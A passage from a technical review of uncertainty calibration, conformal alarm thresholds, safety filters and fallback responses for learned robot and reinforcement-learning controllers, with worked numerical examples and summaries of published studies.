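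ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹).

With ε = 1 cm and 50 steps, the bound is 10 cm if L = 0.9, 50 cm if L = 1 and 11.6 metres if L = 1.1. The bound also assumes that ε holds in every state the rollout visits, including unfamiliar ones.

To remain calibrated, a model's stated uncertainty has to grow at the same rate as its error as the prediction horizon lengthens. *SJEPA* (2026) warns that it may not, because the model repeatedly uses its own uncertain predictions as inputs and may drift into states with little training data. The paper recommends checking calibration separately at each horizon.

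Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, checked the calibration of RWM-U, a published system for training a four-legged robot's policy inside a learned simulator. RWM-U penalizes reward according to the disagreement among five predictors. This disagreement ranked errors very well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the real error over rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds. But the error was within one predicted standard deviation only 4.6% of the time, compared with 68% for a calibrated normal distribution. If the errors were normally distributed, the predicted standard deviation would be about 17 times too small.

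Singh found several causes of the low coverage. The five predictors share most of their layers, which limits how far they can disagree, and the spread of their predictions was too small even at the first step. The system also feeds the average of their predictions back to all five after each step, so they start every step from the same point. This removes the disagreement from earlier steps but not the error. When each predictor continued from its own predictions instead, coverage rose to 33%.

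The predictors' own variance outputs could not fill the gap. In training, the program draws a prediction μ + σz, where z is random noise with variance 1, and penalises its squared distance from the outcome y. On average this penalty is

(y − μ)² + σ²,

which is lowest when σ is zero. The network therefore learns to report no randomness, however random the robot's movements are.

Rescaling the disagreement separately for each horizon restored the correct coverage at one standard deviation but not at two, so the scores remained unreliable for large errors. The test covered one robot with one gait, and Singh trained no policy, so the miscalibration's effect on a policy is unknown. RWM-U's designers did not promise calibrated intervals, and a penalty can work with the wrong scale if someone tunes its weight, but an alarm that stops the robot when the predicted error exceeds 10 cm needs the correct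 scale.

### Correct separately, wrong together

Even if a model is calibrated at every horizon, its separate predictions do not determine the risk of a whole sequence. Suppose a model gives each of the next ten landings a 10% chance of failure. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 65% and the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the only danger is a hidden engine defect, which is present with probability 10% and causes every landing to fail, the chance of at least one failure and the chance of ten are both 10%, even though the separate predictions are the same.

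A joint prediction distinguishes the two cases because it gives probabilities for combinations of outcomes. It also determines what the agent should learn from experience. After one failed landing, the risk for the next is still 10% in the first case but 100% in the second. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this point. An agent that updates its knowledge as data arrive must retain information about joint predictions, even if its score depends only on predicting one outcome at a time.

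Their simplest example is choosing two films for a viewer whose taste is unknown. Half of viewers are sure to like film 1 and dislike film 2, and the other half have the opposite taste. Films 3 and 4 each have a 62% chance of pleasing a random viewer, so each looks better on its own than film 1 or film 2. But a viewer has a 13.5% chance of disliking both of them, while films 1 and 2 together are almost certain to include one that the viewer likes. An agent choosing two backup controllers would face the same problem if both might fail for the same reason.

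Wen and colleagues also showed that good joint predictions are enough for good decisions. Let d be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, from the ideal joint prediction to the agent's. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that acts on its prediction loses at most √(2d) in expected reward. With d = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.2.

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether common methods make good joint predictions. The researchers generated random two-class problems from small neural networks, so they knew the true probabilities. The table gives the calibration error and the divergence from the truth for one outcome and for ten together. Lower values are better throughout.

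| Method | Calibration error | One outcome | Ten outcomes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Dropout | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Ensemble | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Ensemble with random priors | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The first four methods are almost equal at predicting single outcomes. The ensemble with random priors has the worst calibration error in the table, but it predicts ten outcomes together far better than the plain ensemble. Langevin sampling, which draws many networks from an approximate posterior, was better still but needed orders of magnitude more computation. When the same methods had to choose repeatedly among options with unknown rewards, their success was closely related to how well they predicted outcomes together, but not significantly related to how well they predicted single outcomes.

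These problems were small and artificial, and the ten inputs were drawn independently, unlike successive states in a rollout, but the principle still applies to rollouts. In PETS, keeping each particle with one ensemble member amounts to a joint prediction about the whole path, while switching members treats errors at different steps as independent.

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) generalises this design. Its networks take an extra random input z, and holding z fixed across several inputs gives one coherent set of predictions. An ordinary ensemble is the special case in which z is the number of a member, as *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) explains. The 2021 paper also introduces the epinet, a small addition to an existing network. Networks with an epinet made better joint predictions than ensembles of hundreds of networks,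 using a fraction of the computation.

*Position* calls for joint distributions too, but in another sense. It combines the probability of an input with the probability of the outcome given that input:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x).

The first factor, p(x), would be low for a lander at an angle missing from the training data, even if the model confidently predicted the outcome. An agent could need both this factor, which addresses unfamiliar inputs, and the joint predictions of Osband and colleagues, which address links between outcomes. In the paper's photograph test, including p(x) made likely errors much easier to reject, but the test used the true input density, which is unknown in practice.

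### An audit of predicted risks

An agent often only needs to know which of two actions is riskier. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026) tested such comparisons in distributional reinforcement learning, where an agent learns the whole distribution of each action's return instead of its average. Engineers use these distributions to choose cautious actions and monitor safety.

Prasad trained agents with three algorithms, QR-DQN, C51 and IQN, on small versions of the video games Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix, for a total of 33 training runs. In each run, the audit collected 2,000 states from the agent's play and compared the two actions with the highest predicted average return. It measured how far their predicted distributions differed beyond the difference in averages:

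excess gap = W₁ − |μ₁ − μ₂|.

Here W₁ is the average distance between the two distributions' outcomes when they are paired in order from worst to best. If one action always returns 5 and the other always returns 7, W₁ and the difference in averages are both 2, so the gap between them is zero. If the second action instead returns 0 or 10 with equal probability, W₁ is 5, the averages are equal and the gap is 5. A positive gap means that each action has the better outcome in some of the pairs, so a cautious agent and one that maximises the average might choose differently.

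To find the true gap, Prasad saved copies of the simulator at 49 states per run, spread across the ranking of predicted gaps. From each state, Prasad forced each of the two actions 2,000 times and let the agent play on each time. In this audit, a predicted gap counted as refuted if it was larger than the simulated outcomes could plausibly support at 95% confidence. A trade-off counted as confirmed if the simulated gap was larger than chance differences between two halves of the same action's rollouts.

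Two early versions of the audit gave misleading results. In the first, copying the simulator also copied its random number generator, so every rollout had the same future and none of the risk appeared real. The second used 200 rollouts per action, which was too few. Two samples from the same distribution differ slightly by chance, and this noise alone made two-thirds of the predicted trade-offs appear confirmed.

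The table gives the share of predicted gaps that the final audit refuted among the largest 2% in each run.

| Game | QR-DQN | C51 | IQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 84% | 81% | 64% |
| Seaquest | 84% | 95% | 79% |
| Asterix | 66% | 57% | 40% |

After correction for the number of tests, the audit confirmed none of the trade-offs in 1,617 states. The average correlation between predicted and true gaps was between −0.11 and 0.08 for every algorithm and game. Some of the clearest errors were in Breakout, in states where the ball was already lost. All 2,000 futures gave the same return, but the agent's distributions showed a risk trade-off.

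The high refutation rates need careful interpretation because only a large prediction can be refuted. Prasad therefore randomly shuffled QR-DQN's predicted gaps among the states in each run and repeated the test. The audit refuted 81% of the largest shuffled gaps, compared with 79% of the real ones, so the agents placed their largest predicted risks no better than chance.

The audit could detect real risks. Prasad built a ten-step corridor where the agent chose at each step between a fixed reward of 0.5 and a gamble with the same average. QR-DQN learned these risks well, with a correlation of 0.92, and the audit confirmed 97% of the tested states. The others had gambles of size zero. In a version with much smaller gambles, the audit confirmed 96 to 100% of the real trade-offs, with a correlation of 0.89.

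### Advice, repairs and limits

Prasad also tested whether the distributions helped agents choose the safer action, judged by the average return in the worst 10% of outcomes. At the states with the largest predicted gaps, QR-DQN's choice was right 81% of the time in Breakout, compared with 44% when choosing by the overall average. Using the distributions made choices worse in Seaquest, where the figures were 34% and 63%. In Asterix they were 52% and 48%. QR-DQN could do well in Breakout despite the near-zero correlation because the average of the worst outcomes also changes when a whole distribution moves up or down. Prasad found no way to tell from the model alone whether the distributions would help in a given game.

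Three repairs failed to make the predicted gaps reliable. Training QR-DQN to maximise its worst outcomes still left 88 to 98% of the largest gaps refuted. Averaging five networks reduced the refutation rate from 95% to 57% in Asterix and recovered eight real trade-offs in Breakout, but in Seaquest the rate fell only from 100% to 98%. The correlation between predicted and true gaps remained low in all three games.

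Prasad tested recalibration by fitting the best non-decreasing map from predicted to true gaps on one set of states and applying it to another. In the corridor, this corrected the scale and kept nearly all the real trade-offs. It failed in the games, where the map that reduced refutations shrank the largest gaps to 12–22% of their size and left no useful predictions of risk. Like the random uncertainties discussed earlier, the predicted gaps in the games contained no information to rescale.

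The audit covers distributions of returns, mainly in three small games, and does not test dynamics models. Prasad also examined ready-made agents for full-size Atari games and refuted all of the 14 largest gaps in Breakout but only 2 of 14 in Seaquest. Those agents had trained without the random action repeats used in the audit, so Prasad does not count these results as an independent replication. The method needs a simulator that can restart from a saved state thousands of times, which a physical robot can only approximate.

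The audit also did not test OOD detection, because all the audited states came from the agents' own play in the games they had trained on. It compared the spread with randomness in the game, which is aleatoric uncertainty. A spread that misjudges this randomness might still increase in unfamiliar states, but an engineer would have to test that separately.

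## Setting an alarm threshold with a known error rate

Conformal prediction lets an engineer limit how often an alarm sounds in normal operation, even if the score behind it is badly calibrated. It does this by ranking a new episode's scores against those of recorded normal episodes. Whether the alarm also catches unfamiliar states depends on the score.

### Many steps and rare events

A false-alarm rate that looks low per step can be unusable over a whole episode. A detector that goes off on 5% of normal steps will produce an average of 25 false alarms in a normal 500-step landing. By the union bound, the chance of at least one false alarm is at most the sum of the chances at each step, so an engineer can keep it to at most 5% for the whole landing by allowing 5%/500 = 0.01% per step.

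That allowance is often stricter than necessary, because scores at neighbouring steps tend to rise together and false alarms cluster. An average of 25 false alarms per landing could come from 500 in one landing out of twenty and none in the others, which would already give an episode rate of 5%. The 0.01% allowance is also hard to apply, because finding a score that normal flights exceed once in 10,000 steps takes far more than 10,000 recorded steps.

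A second problem is that most alarms can be false when unfamiliar states are rare. Suppose one state in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of them with a false-positive rate of 34.5%, the average for ensemble disagreement in the larger study by Mittag and colleagues. In a million steps, it catches 950 of the 1,000 unfamiliar states but also raises false alarms on about 345,000 normal ones, so only about 0.3% of its alarms are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

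### A threshold from 99 normal episodes

To use conformal prediction, the engineer records 99 normal episodes that were not used to train the detector and keeps only the highest score from each. The 95th smallest of these 99 scores becomes the alarm threshold. In a new episode, the alarm sounds if any score exceeds the threshold.

This gives a 5% error rate per episode because of how ranks work. If the new episode is normal and comes from the same process as the other 99, its highest score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks. It exceeds the 95th smallest of the others only if it holds one of the top five ranks, which has a probability of 5%. In general, for N episodes and an acceptable rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest maximum, where

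k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. The argument needs no kernel or norm, unlike the Gaussian process bounds. It also allows any dependence between the steps of an episode, since each episode contributes only one number.

Low error rates need many episodes, because k cannot be larger than N. A 5% rate needs at least 19 episodes and a 0.1% rate at least 999. At these minimums, the threshold is the largest of the recorded maxima. With 99 episodes and a target of 0.1%, k would be 100, so only an alarm that never sounds could meet the target.

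When faults are rare, a very low false alarm rate may be necessary. If one landing in 1,000 has a fault, a 5% rate produces about 50 false alarms for at most one correct alarm, while a 0.1% rate produces about one false alarm. Researchers usually accept rates far higher than 0.1%. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) sets the threshold at the 90% quantile of the maxima, which allows a false alarm in roughly one in ten successful runs.

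The "+ 1" in the formula matters for small samples. With 20 episodes, the ordinary 95% quantile is the 19th smallest of the episode maxima, and the maximum of a new normal episode exceeds it with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, omits the correction and therefore describes its error level as approximate.

Even with the correction, the 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have recorded. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) point out in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* that the true rate for any one set follows a Beta distribution. With 99 episodes, the standard deviation of this rate is about 2.2 percentage points. With 19 episodes, the rate has a 14% chance of being above 10%.

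### A limit on false alarms only

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states the guarantee precisely. The probability that a new successful episode triggers a false alarm at any point is at most the chosen rate, if the new episode and the calibration episodes are drawn independently from the same distribution. The guarantee does not cover failed or unfamiliar episodes, and, as with recalibration, even random scores would satisfy it.

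The choice of score made a very large difference in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026). Huang, Cai and colleagues tested detectors on four surgical tasks, two simulated and two on a real robot with synthetic tissue. For each task, they set each score's threshold at its highest value in 19 successful runs, aiming for a 5% false-alarm rate. They then tested the detectors on 320 failed and 80 successful runs.

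Their own score uses a model trained only on successful demonstrations, which learns to turn random noise into plausible features of a camera image a few steps ahead. To score a real outcome, they run this process in reverse and measure how extreme the noise would have to be to produce it. The table gives results for the camera on the robot's wrist, except for the last two scores, which do not depend on the camera view.

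| Score | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed model (their method) | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| Unfamiliarity of the current observation | 61.9% | 2.5% |
| Error of a single prediction, same model | 19.7% | 7.5% |
| Predictive uncertainty, same model | 4.1% | 0% |
| Change in disagreement among three policies | 32.2% | 2.5% |
| Entropy of the policy's actions | 29.4% | 0% |

Predictive uncertainty missed 96% of the failures, though an operator who saw only the false-alarm rates might choose it. Even when Huang and colleagues chose thresholds afterwards to allow 5% false alarms on the test runs themselves, it detected only 6.9% of failures. Like disagreement, it ignores what actually happened. Prediction error takes the outcome into account but compares it with a single forecast, so it may also penalise harmless variation. The method's advantage depended on the camera. With a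 fixed view of the workspace, it detected 46.2% of failures.

Prashant and colleagues train five autoencoders to reconstruct the next state given the current one, and raise an alarm when all five reconstruction errors are above a threshold. They describe the detector as guaranteeing a true-positive rate, but they calibrate it only on errors from the training environment, and a guarantee about detection would require information about the cases to be detected. They tested it in four simulated environments with 2,000 episodes each, half of them with altered physics or disturbed actions. The overall AUROC ranged from 0.759 to 0.875, between 0.01 and 0.08 higher than the best earlier detector in each environment.

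Those results support the score but not the guarantee, since AUROC does not depend on a threshold. A threshold set from errors on normal steps limits missed detections only if unfamiliar steps produce errors at least as large, which is a separate assumption. For a 95% detection rate, the published algorithm puts the threshold at the 5th percentile of normal errors. At least one of the five errors falls below that on at most 25% of normal steps, so the algorithm raises false alarms on at least 75% of normal steps. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing a high detection rate also produces a high false-positive rate.

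With labelled failures, an engineer can instead calibrate the threshold to limit the chance of accepting a failure. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) examines the drawback of this approach. If the model represents a safe state and a dangerous one identically, a filter that rarely accepts the dangerous state must also reject the safe one.

### Thresholds that vary during an episode

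A constant threshold can be too high for the parts of a task where the score is normally low. Suppose the lander's normal score is about 1 in mid-flight and 5 at touchdown. A threshold of 6 avoids false alarms at touchdown but misses a mid-flight score of 4, which is far above normal for that phase.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which uses a band that follows the score's normal course. The method uses one group of successful runs to compute the average score μₜ at each step and a scale sₜ for its variation. For every run in a second group, it finds the largest value of (score − μₜ)/sₜ. It then takes a high quantile h of these values and sets the threshold at μₜ + hsₜ. Because each run in the second group contributes one number, the ranking argument still covers the whole episode.

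Xu and colleagues tested nine scores on robot policies that imitate human demonstrations, in four simulated tasks and two real ones (folding a towel and cleaning up a spill). With the best score for each case, the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. Huang and colleagues adapted the most consistent score, which measures how unusual an observation is, for the second row of their table.

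Xu and colleagues set the width of each band using over 500 successful runs for one of the main policies in simulation, but only 12 to 23 on the real robots, where the target error rate was still 5%. Twelve runs cannot guarantee an error rate below 1/13, or 7.7%. They also noticed that changing the target rate had little effect on the real robots, because with so few runs the same calibration value often sets the threshold.

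The bands calibrated under normal conditions worked well when the researchers moved a simulated camera by 10 centimetres. They worked much less well on the real tasks when the towel started crumpled beside an unfamiliar spatula, or was a new colour. Sometimes nearly every successful run triggered an alarm, though Xu and colleagues suggest that some of these runs were so slow and jerky that the alarms were perhaps justified. Recalibrating on successful runs from the new conditions helped, but engineers can do that only once they know about the change.

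A varying threshold can perform worse than a fixed one. In the surgical tests, it reduced the main method's false alarms from 2.5% to zero but also lowered detection from 95.6% to 87.5%. For action entropy, it raised false alarms from zero to 17.5% and lowered detection from 29.4% to 10%.

### Calibrated uncertainty in a safety filter

Seo and colleagues use a conformal threshold to prevent actions as well as raise alarms. Their latent safety filter uses a world model to compress camera images into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and to predict how an action will change that state. A value function trained on these predictions estimates whether the robot could still avoid failure after a proposed action. If not, a fallback policy acts instead.

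To limit model exploitation, Seo and colleagues add an ensemble and, when training the value function, treat any step where its members disagree strongly as a failure. Their measure of disagreement resembles mutual information but uses a different kind of entropy that is quick to compute for Gaussian distributions.

They found that thresholds based on each trajectory's maximum score were too high, because a few noisy scores in normal trajectories pushed them up. They instead took the 95th percentile of scores within each trajectory and applied the conformal ranking to those percentiles across trajectories. With 95% probability, at least 95% of the steps in a new normal trajectory will be below the resulting threshold. This still allows up to 25 false alarms in a normal 500-step trajectory, a rate that the conformal maximum was meant to prevent.

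In a simulated driving task, a car had to avoid a region that never appeared in its 1,000 training trajectories. With the calibrated threshold, the filter correctly classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut accuracy on unsafe states to 43%, and lowering it by 0.3 cut accuracy on safe states to 85%. The calibrated threshold worked well here, but it was chosen without using any unsafe states, so it could not have been tuned to balance the two accuracies.

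In a second simulation, a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack. Over 1,000 starting positions, it failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with a filter that ignored uncertainty, and 20% with the uncertainty-aware filter. Using the variance of the ensemble's mean predictions as the score lowered failures to 18% but raised unfinished runs from 8% to 28%. For a real robot playing Jenga, Seo and colleagues set the threshold from only 30 trajectories and relaxed both error rates to 10%. They stress that the guarantee covers the uncertainty threshold, not the safety of the whole system.

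### When new episodes are no longer comparable

The ranking argument requires the new episode and the calibration episodes to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change the probability of the data. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists ordinary reasons why exchangeability fails once a robot is in use, including worn hardware, drifting sensors, different operators and changed surroundings.

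A new policy also breaks exchangeability, because its normal episodes may reach higher scores than the old policy's. Weighting the old episodes, as Mittal and Gupta did, can help if those episodes include enough of the new behaviour. A new task causes a similar problem. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates thresholds on successful runs of some robot tasks and applies them to others. It acknowledges that exchangeability then holds only approximately, and relies on the observation that successful runs had similar scores across tasks.

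An alarm can also change the data that follow it. Until the first alarm, a flight is the same as it would have been without a monitor, so the limit on the chance of a first false alarm still holds. After that, the fallback may take the craft through states that no calibration flight contains, where the threshold has no known error rate.

Recalibrating an alarm can raise its false alarm rate if the data exclude the flights it interrupted. Suppose an alarm interrupts 5% of normal flights, and the engineer recalibrates it to the same 5% rate using only the uninterrupted ones. The highest normal scores are missing from the data, so the new threshold is lower, and 9.75% of normal flights exceed it. Repeating the process would lower the threshold again.

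### Adjusting to errors during use

Adaptive conformal inference, introduced by Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drops the assumption of exchangeability and corrects itself from its recent errors. At each step it produces a region that should contain the next outcome, such as all next states within some distance of the predicted one. It then updates the nominal error rate αₜ that determines the region's size:

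αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target error rate, γ is a step size, and errₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the region (a miss) and 0 otherwise (a hit). With α = 5% and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.00475, which makes the next region larger. A hit raises αₜ by 0.00025, so it takes nineteen hits to offset one miss.

Gibbs and Candès proved that, however the data change, the share of misses over T steps differs from α by at most

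(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(Tγ).

Starting from α₁ = 5%, this limit is 0.2 percentage points after 100,000 steps but 38 points after 500, so it guarantees little within one landing. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one because it applies only to the average over the whole stream. The method can still adapt well in practice. In the original tests on stock-market volatility, its intervals for one company's shares kept roughly their intended 90% coverage through the 2008 financial crisis, while fixed-rate intervals did not.

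Applying the same rule directly to an alarm threshold could suppress alarms that are still needed. If the lander's changed engine increased every prediction error, the threshold would rise until only about 5% of steps triggered an alarm, even though the engine had not returned to normal. The size of the adapted region is a better warning because it stays large as long as the errors do.

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses conformal calibration in a latent safety filter. At every step, the filter compares the predicted latent state with the one inferred from the camera and uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction. It then judges the proposed action by the most dangerous latent state within that radius. Conformal calibration on recorded trajectories caps the radius so that the filter does not consider wildly implausible states.

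Cao and Bansal's guarantee limits how often the true error exceeds the radius. With the settings of their robot-arm simulation, the guarantee is that, with 95% probability, this happens on at most about 33% of the steps in a 500-step episode. The guarantee requires exchangeability, which they note can fail if the calibration trajectories contain no recovery actions. They do not claim a formal guarantee of safety.

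The experiments provide better support. In one, a simulated car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The ensemble score used by Seo and colleagues stayed below its calibrated threshold until the car crashed, because the images looked familiar and the ensemble members agreed. The prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the zone, and the new filter steered it away in time.

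The same ensemble score was too sensitive in a simulated task with a robot arm. When Cao and Bansal changed the model's time step or delayed its observations, the filter based on that score had the fewest failures of any method, but it often stalled and left the task unfinished. They also compared four filters, including their own, by replaying recorded actions in 480 runs on a real arm that threw a tomato into a bin. When the camera images were delayed, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the other three.

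## What the agent does after an alarm

A threshold with a known error rate determines how often an alarm sounds in normal operation, but not how the agent should respond. The agent could stop, switch to a backup controller, choose more cautiously or ask a person. The right response depends on the drawbacks of each and whether it would prevent the failure.

### The cost of intervening

Let p be the probability that the agent fails if it continues, C the cost of a failure and c the cost of intervening. If the intervention always prevents the failure, the agent should intervene when

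pC > c.

Suppose a crash of the lander costs $1,000,000 and a handover to a remote pilot costs $20,000. The agent should hand over whenever p, the probability of a crash if it continues, exceeds 2%. On one landing approach the true probability is 8%, so continuing has an expected cost of $80,000. If the agent's estimate is ten times too low, at 0.8%, it calculates an expected cost of only $8,000 and continues. This mistake costs $60,000 more on average than a handover would.

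Interventions can fail too. If the probability of failure after intervening is q, the condition becomes

(p − q)C > c.

With p = 8% and q = 7%, a handover costs more than the $10,000 of expected damage it avoids, even though the estimate of p is correct. An uncertainty score provides no information about q, so engineers have to measure it by testing the fallback in the kinds of states that trigger alarms.

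C also varies between actions. The survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) notes that slight uncertainty may be acceptable when the agent can undo an action but unacceptable when it can't. A single alarm threshold for all actions does not account for this difference.

| Response | What the score must get right |
|---|---|
| Stopping | Whether continuing is riskier than stopping here, while a safe stop is still possible |
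| Backup controller | Whether the policy is about to fail, while the backup can still recover |
| Pessimistic choice | The size of the uncertainty for each action, on the same scale as the action's value |
| Asking a person, at a price per request | The probability of failure itself |
| Asking a person, with a fixed number of requests | Mainly the order of the cases |

If the pilot can take over only five of every hundred landings, and a handover helps equally in all of them, the agent should hand over the five with the highest probability of failure. It would choose the same five if its estimates of those probabilities were all ten times too low.

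### When stopping is the hazard

Stopping after an alarm suits a robot arm at a table, but a lander cannot stop in mid-air, and a car that stops at a junction blocks it. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat dark lights as four-way stops but sometimes request a confirmation check before they go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the requests created a backlog, and some delayed replies added to the congestion.

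Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that companies generally program self-driving cars to stop and ask for remote help when they are unsure. He attributed the cars' problems during a power outage to an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. The outage also disrupted mobile networks (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025), and a car that loses its connection cannot request help.

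If staff can answer 20 requests a minute and an outage raises a large fleet's requests from the usual 17 a minute to 50, the queue grows by 30 cars a minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to answer. Each car's alarm may have had an acceptable false-alarm rate on ordinary days, but that rate does not apply when one event makes the whole fleet uncertain at once. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about outages so that they would proceed more decisively.

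In July 2026 the US road safety agency said it had found a pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). Under a new rule, California penalises companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). In the cost rule, such a penalty raises c for any fallback that might leave a car standing in the road.

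### Alarms that come too late

A correct alarm is useless if it comes too late for the fallback to work. Suppose the lander is falling at 10 m/s and its engine can slow it by 2 m/s every second. It needs 10²/(2 × 2) = 25 metres to stop. At a height of 30 metres, it has five metres to spare, or half a second, which is 25 steps if the agent acts 50 times a second. In the larger study by Mittag and colleagues, alarms based on one model's prediction error came after about 12 steps on average, and those based on ensemble disagreement after 27. With those delays, the first alarm would leave the lander enough room to stop, but the second would come slightly too late.

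One solution is to act before the robot reaches an uncertain state. The safety filter of Seo and colleagues tracks the world model's uncertainty as part of the state, so it can steer the robot away while conditions are still familiar if its current course leads to unfamiliar ones.

Another approach is to restrict normal operation so that the agent can always reach a safe fallback. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, give the example of a delivery drone that lands when its camera-based perception fails. Landing is dangerous above trees or a road. They therefore define a recovery set, the safe states within which a simple controller can keep the system indefinitely without the failed perception. These include the drone being at rest in a field.

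At every step, the planner computes a normal plan and a fallback plan. The fallback plan must reach the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, using only measurements that remain reliable. The planner rejects any action that would leave it without a fallback plan, so the drone may take a longer route over open ground.

The alarm in this system must sound when the perception error exceeds the normal controller's limit. Raising this limit makes normal operation more cautious, but lowering it triggers the fallback more often. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone set the alarm threshold with conformal prediction, using examples of failed perception from the new conditions, so their safety guarantee does not cover conditions that were not sampled.

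Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone tested the approach on a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway by camera and whose perception network was trained on data from clear mornings. In 20 runs without the fallback, rain began after 20 seconds, the position estimates deteriorated immediately, and the aircraft left the runway every time. They report that with the fallback, the aircraft stayed safe and there were few false alarms. Calibration took orders of magnitude fewer examples than training the perception network.

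### Choosing the best pessimistic estimate

An agent can also respond to uncertainty without handing over control, by choosing the action with the best pessimistic estimate. A common way to do this is to subtract a multiple of the uncertainty from each action's expected return, as in offline training, but while the agent is running. In the earlier example, the risky action had a reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 3, so with a multiple of two it scored 4, below the familiar action's 5. If both uncertainties are ten times too small, the risky action scores 9.4 and the familiar one 5.9, so the agent chooses the risky action.

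The two uncertainties are in the same order in both cases, so correct ranking is not enough. Multiplying by 20 would correct uncertainties that are too small by that factor in every state, but no single multiplier can correct them if the error varies from state to state.

Robust imitative planning, from Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, applies pessimism to driving. Several networks learn from demonstrations how likely an expert would be to drive a given path y in a scene x. The planner chooses the path that maximises

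minₖ log qₖ(y | x),

where qₖ is network k's likelihood, plus a term that favours paths ending near the goal. A second version replaces the minimum with the average. The following invented log-likelihoods show how the two can differ.

| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the roundabout now | −1 | −1 | −9 | −3.7 | −9 |
| Slow down first | −4 | −4 | −5 | −4.3 | −5 |

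The agent would enter if it ranked paths by their average likelihood across the networks, but slow down if it ranked them by their worst case. The worst-case ranking also depends on the networks' scales. If one network gave every path a much lower likelihood than the others, the minimum would always come from that network, which alone would determine the choice. The ranking by average would not change, because lowering all of one network's values by the same amount lowers every path's average equally.

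Filos and colleagues trained the planners in one simulated town and tested them on unfamiliar kinds of road, with 40 to 70 runs for each kind. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the destination without an accident or a traffic violation.

| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74.3 | 70.0 | 20.0 |
| Ensemble, most optimistic network | 68.6 | 75.0 | 6.0 |
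| Ensemble, average | 84.3 | 97.5 | 38.0 |
| Ensemble, worst case | 87.1 | 87.5 | 42.0 |

Using the ensemble cautiously helped on every kind of road, but the standard errors were as large as 14 points, so the results do not show that planning for the ensemble's worst case is better than planning for its average. Most attempts at roundabouts still failed. A pessimistic planner can reject a path to which one network assigns a low probability, but it cannot find a good path if none of the networks has learned to recognize one.

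In those cases, the ensemble can still warn someone. Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes per method that ended in a crash and examined the scores from four seconds before the crash. The variance of the networks' log-likelihoods was a useful detector, but a single network's likelihood was not. A car going 50 km/h takes two seconds to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s², so a four-second warning leaves two seconds for someone to react.

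An extended version prompts the driver to take over when the variance passes a threshold, then trains on the driver's actions. In simulations where an automatic driver replaced the human, success on the hardest tasks rose with the number of demonstrations. The method needs many demonstrations and can forget earlier skills as it learns new ones.

### Robots that ask for help

*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) describes several ways to decide when an agent should ask a question. Some systems put a threshold on the agent's confidence, some weigh the expected benefit of a question against its downsides, and others use calibrated prediction sets.

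*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask a person for help. A language model proposes four possible next steps, the program adds a fifth option, "not listed here", and the model gives a confidence for each. KnowNo uses conformal prediction to calculate a cut-off from about 400 labelled examples, and the options above the cut-off form the prediction set. If the set contains one option, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks a person to choose. For instance, an instruction to put "the bowl" in the microwave may leave both a plastic and a metal bowl in the set.

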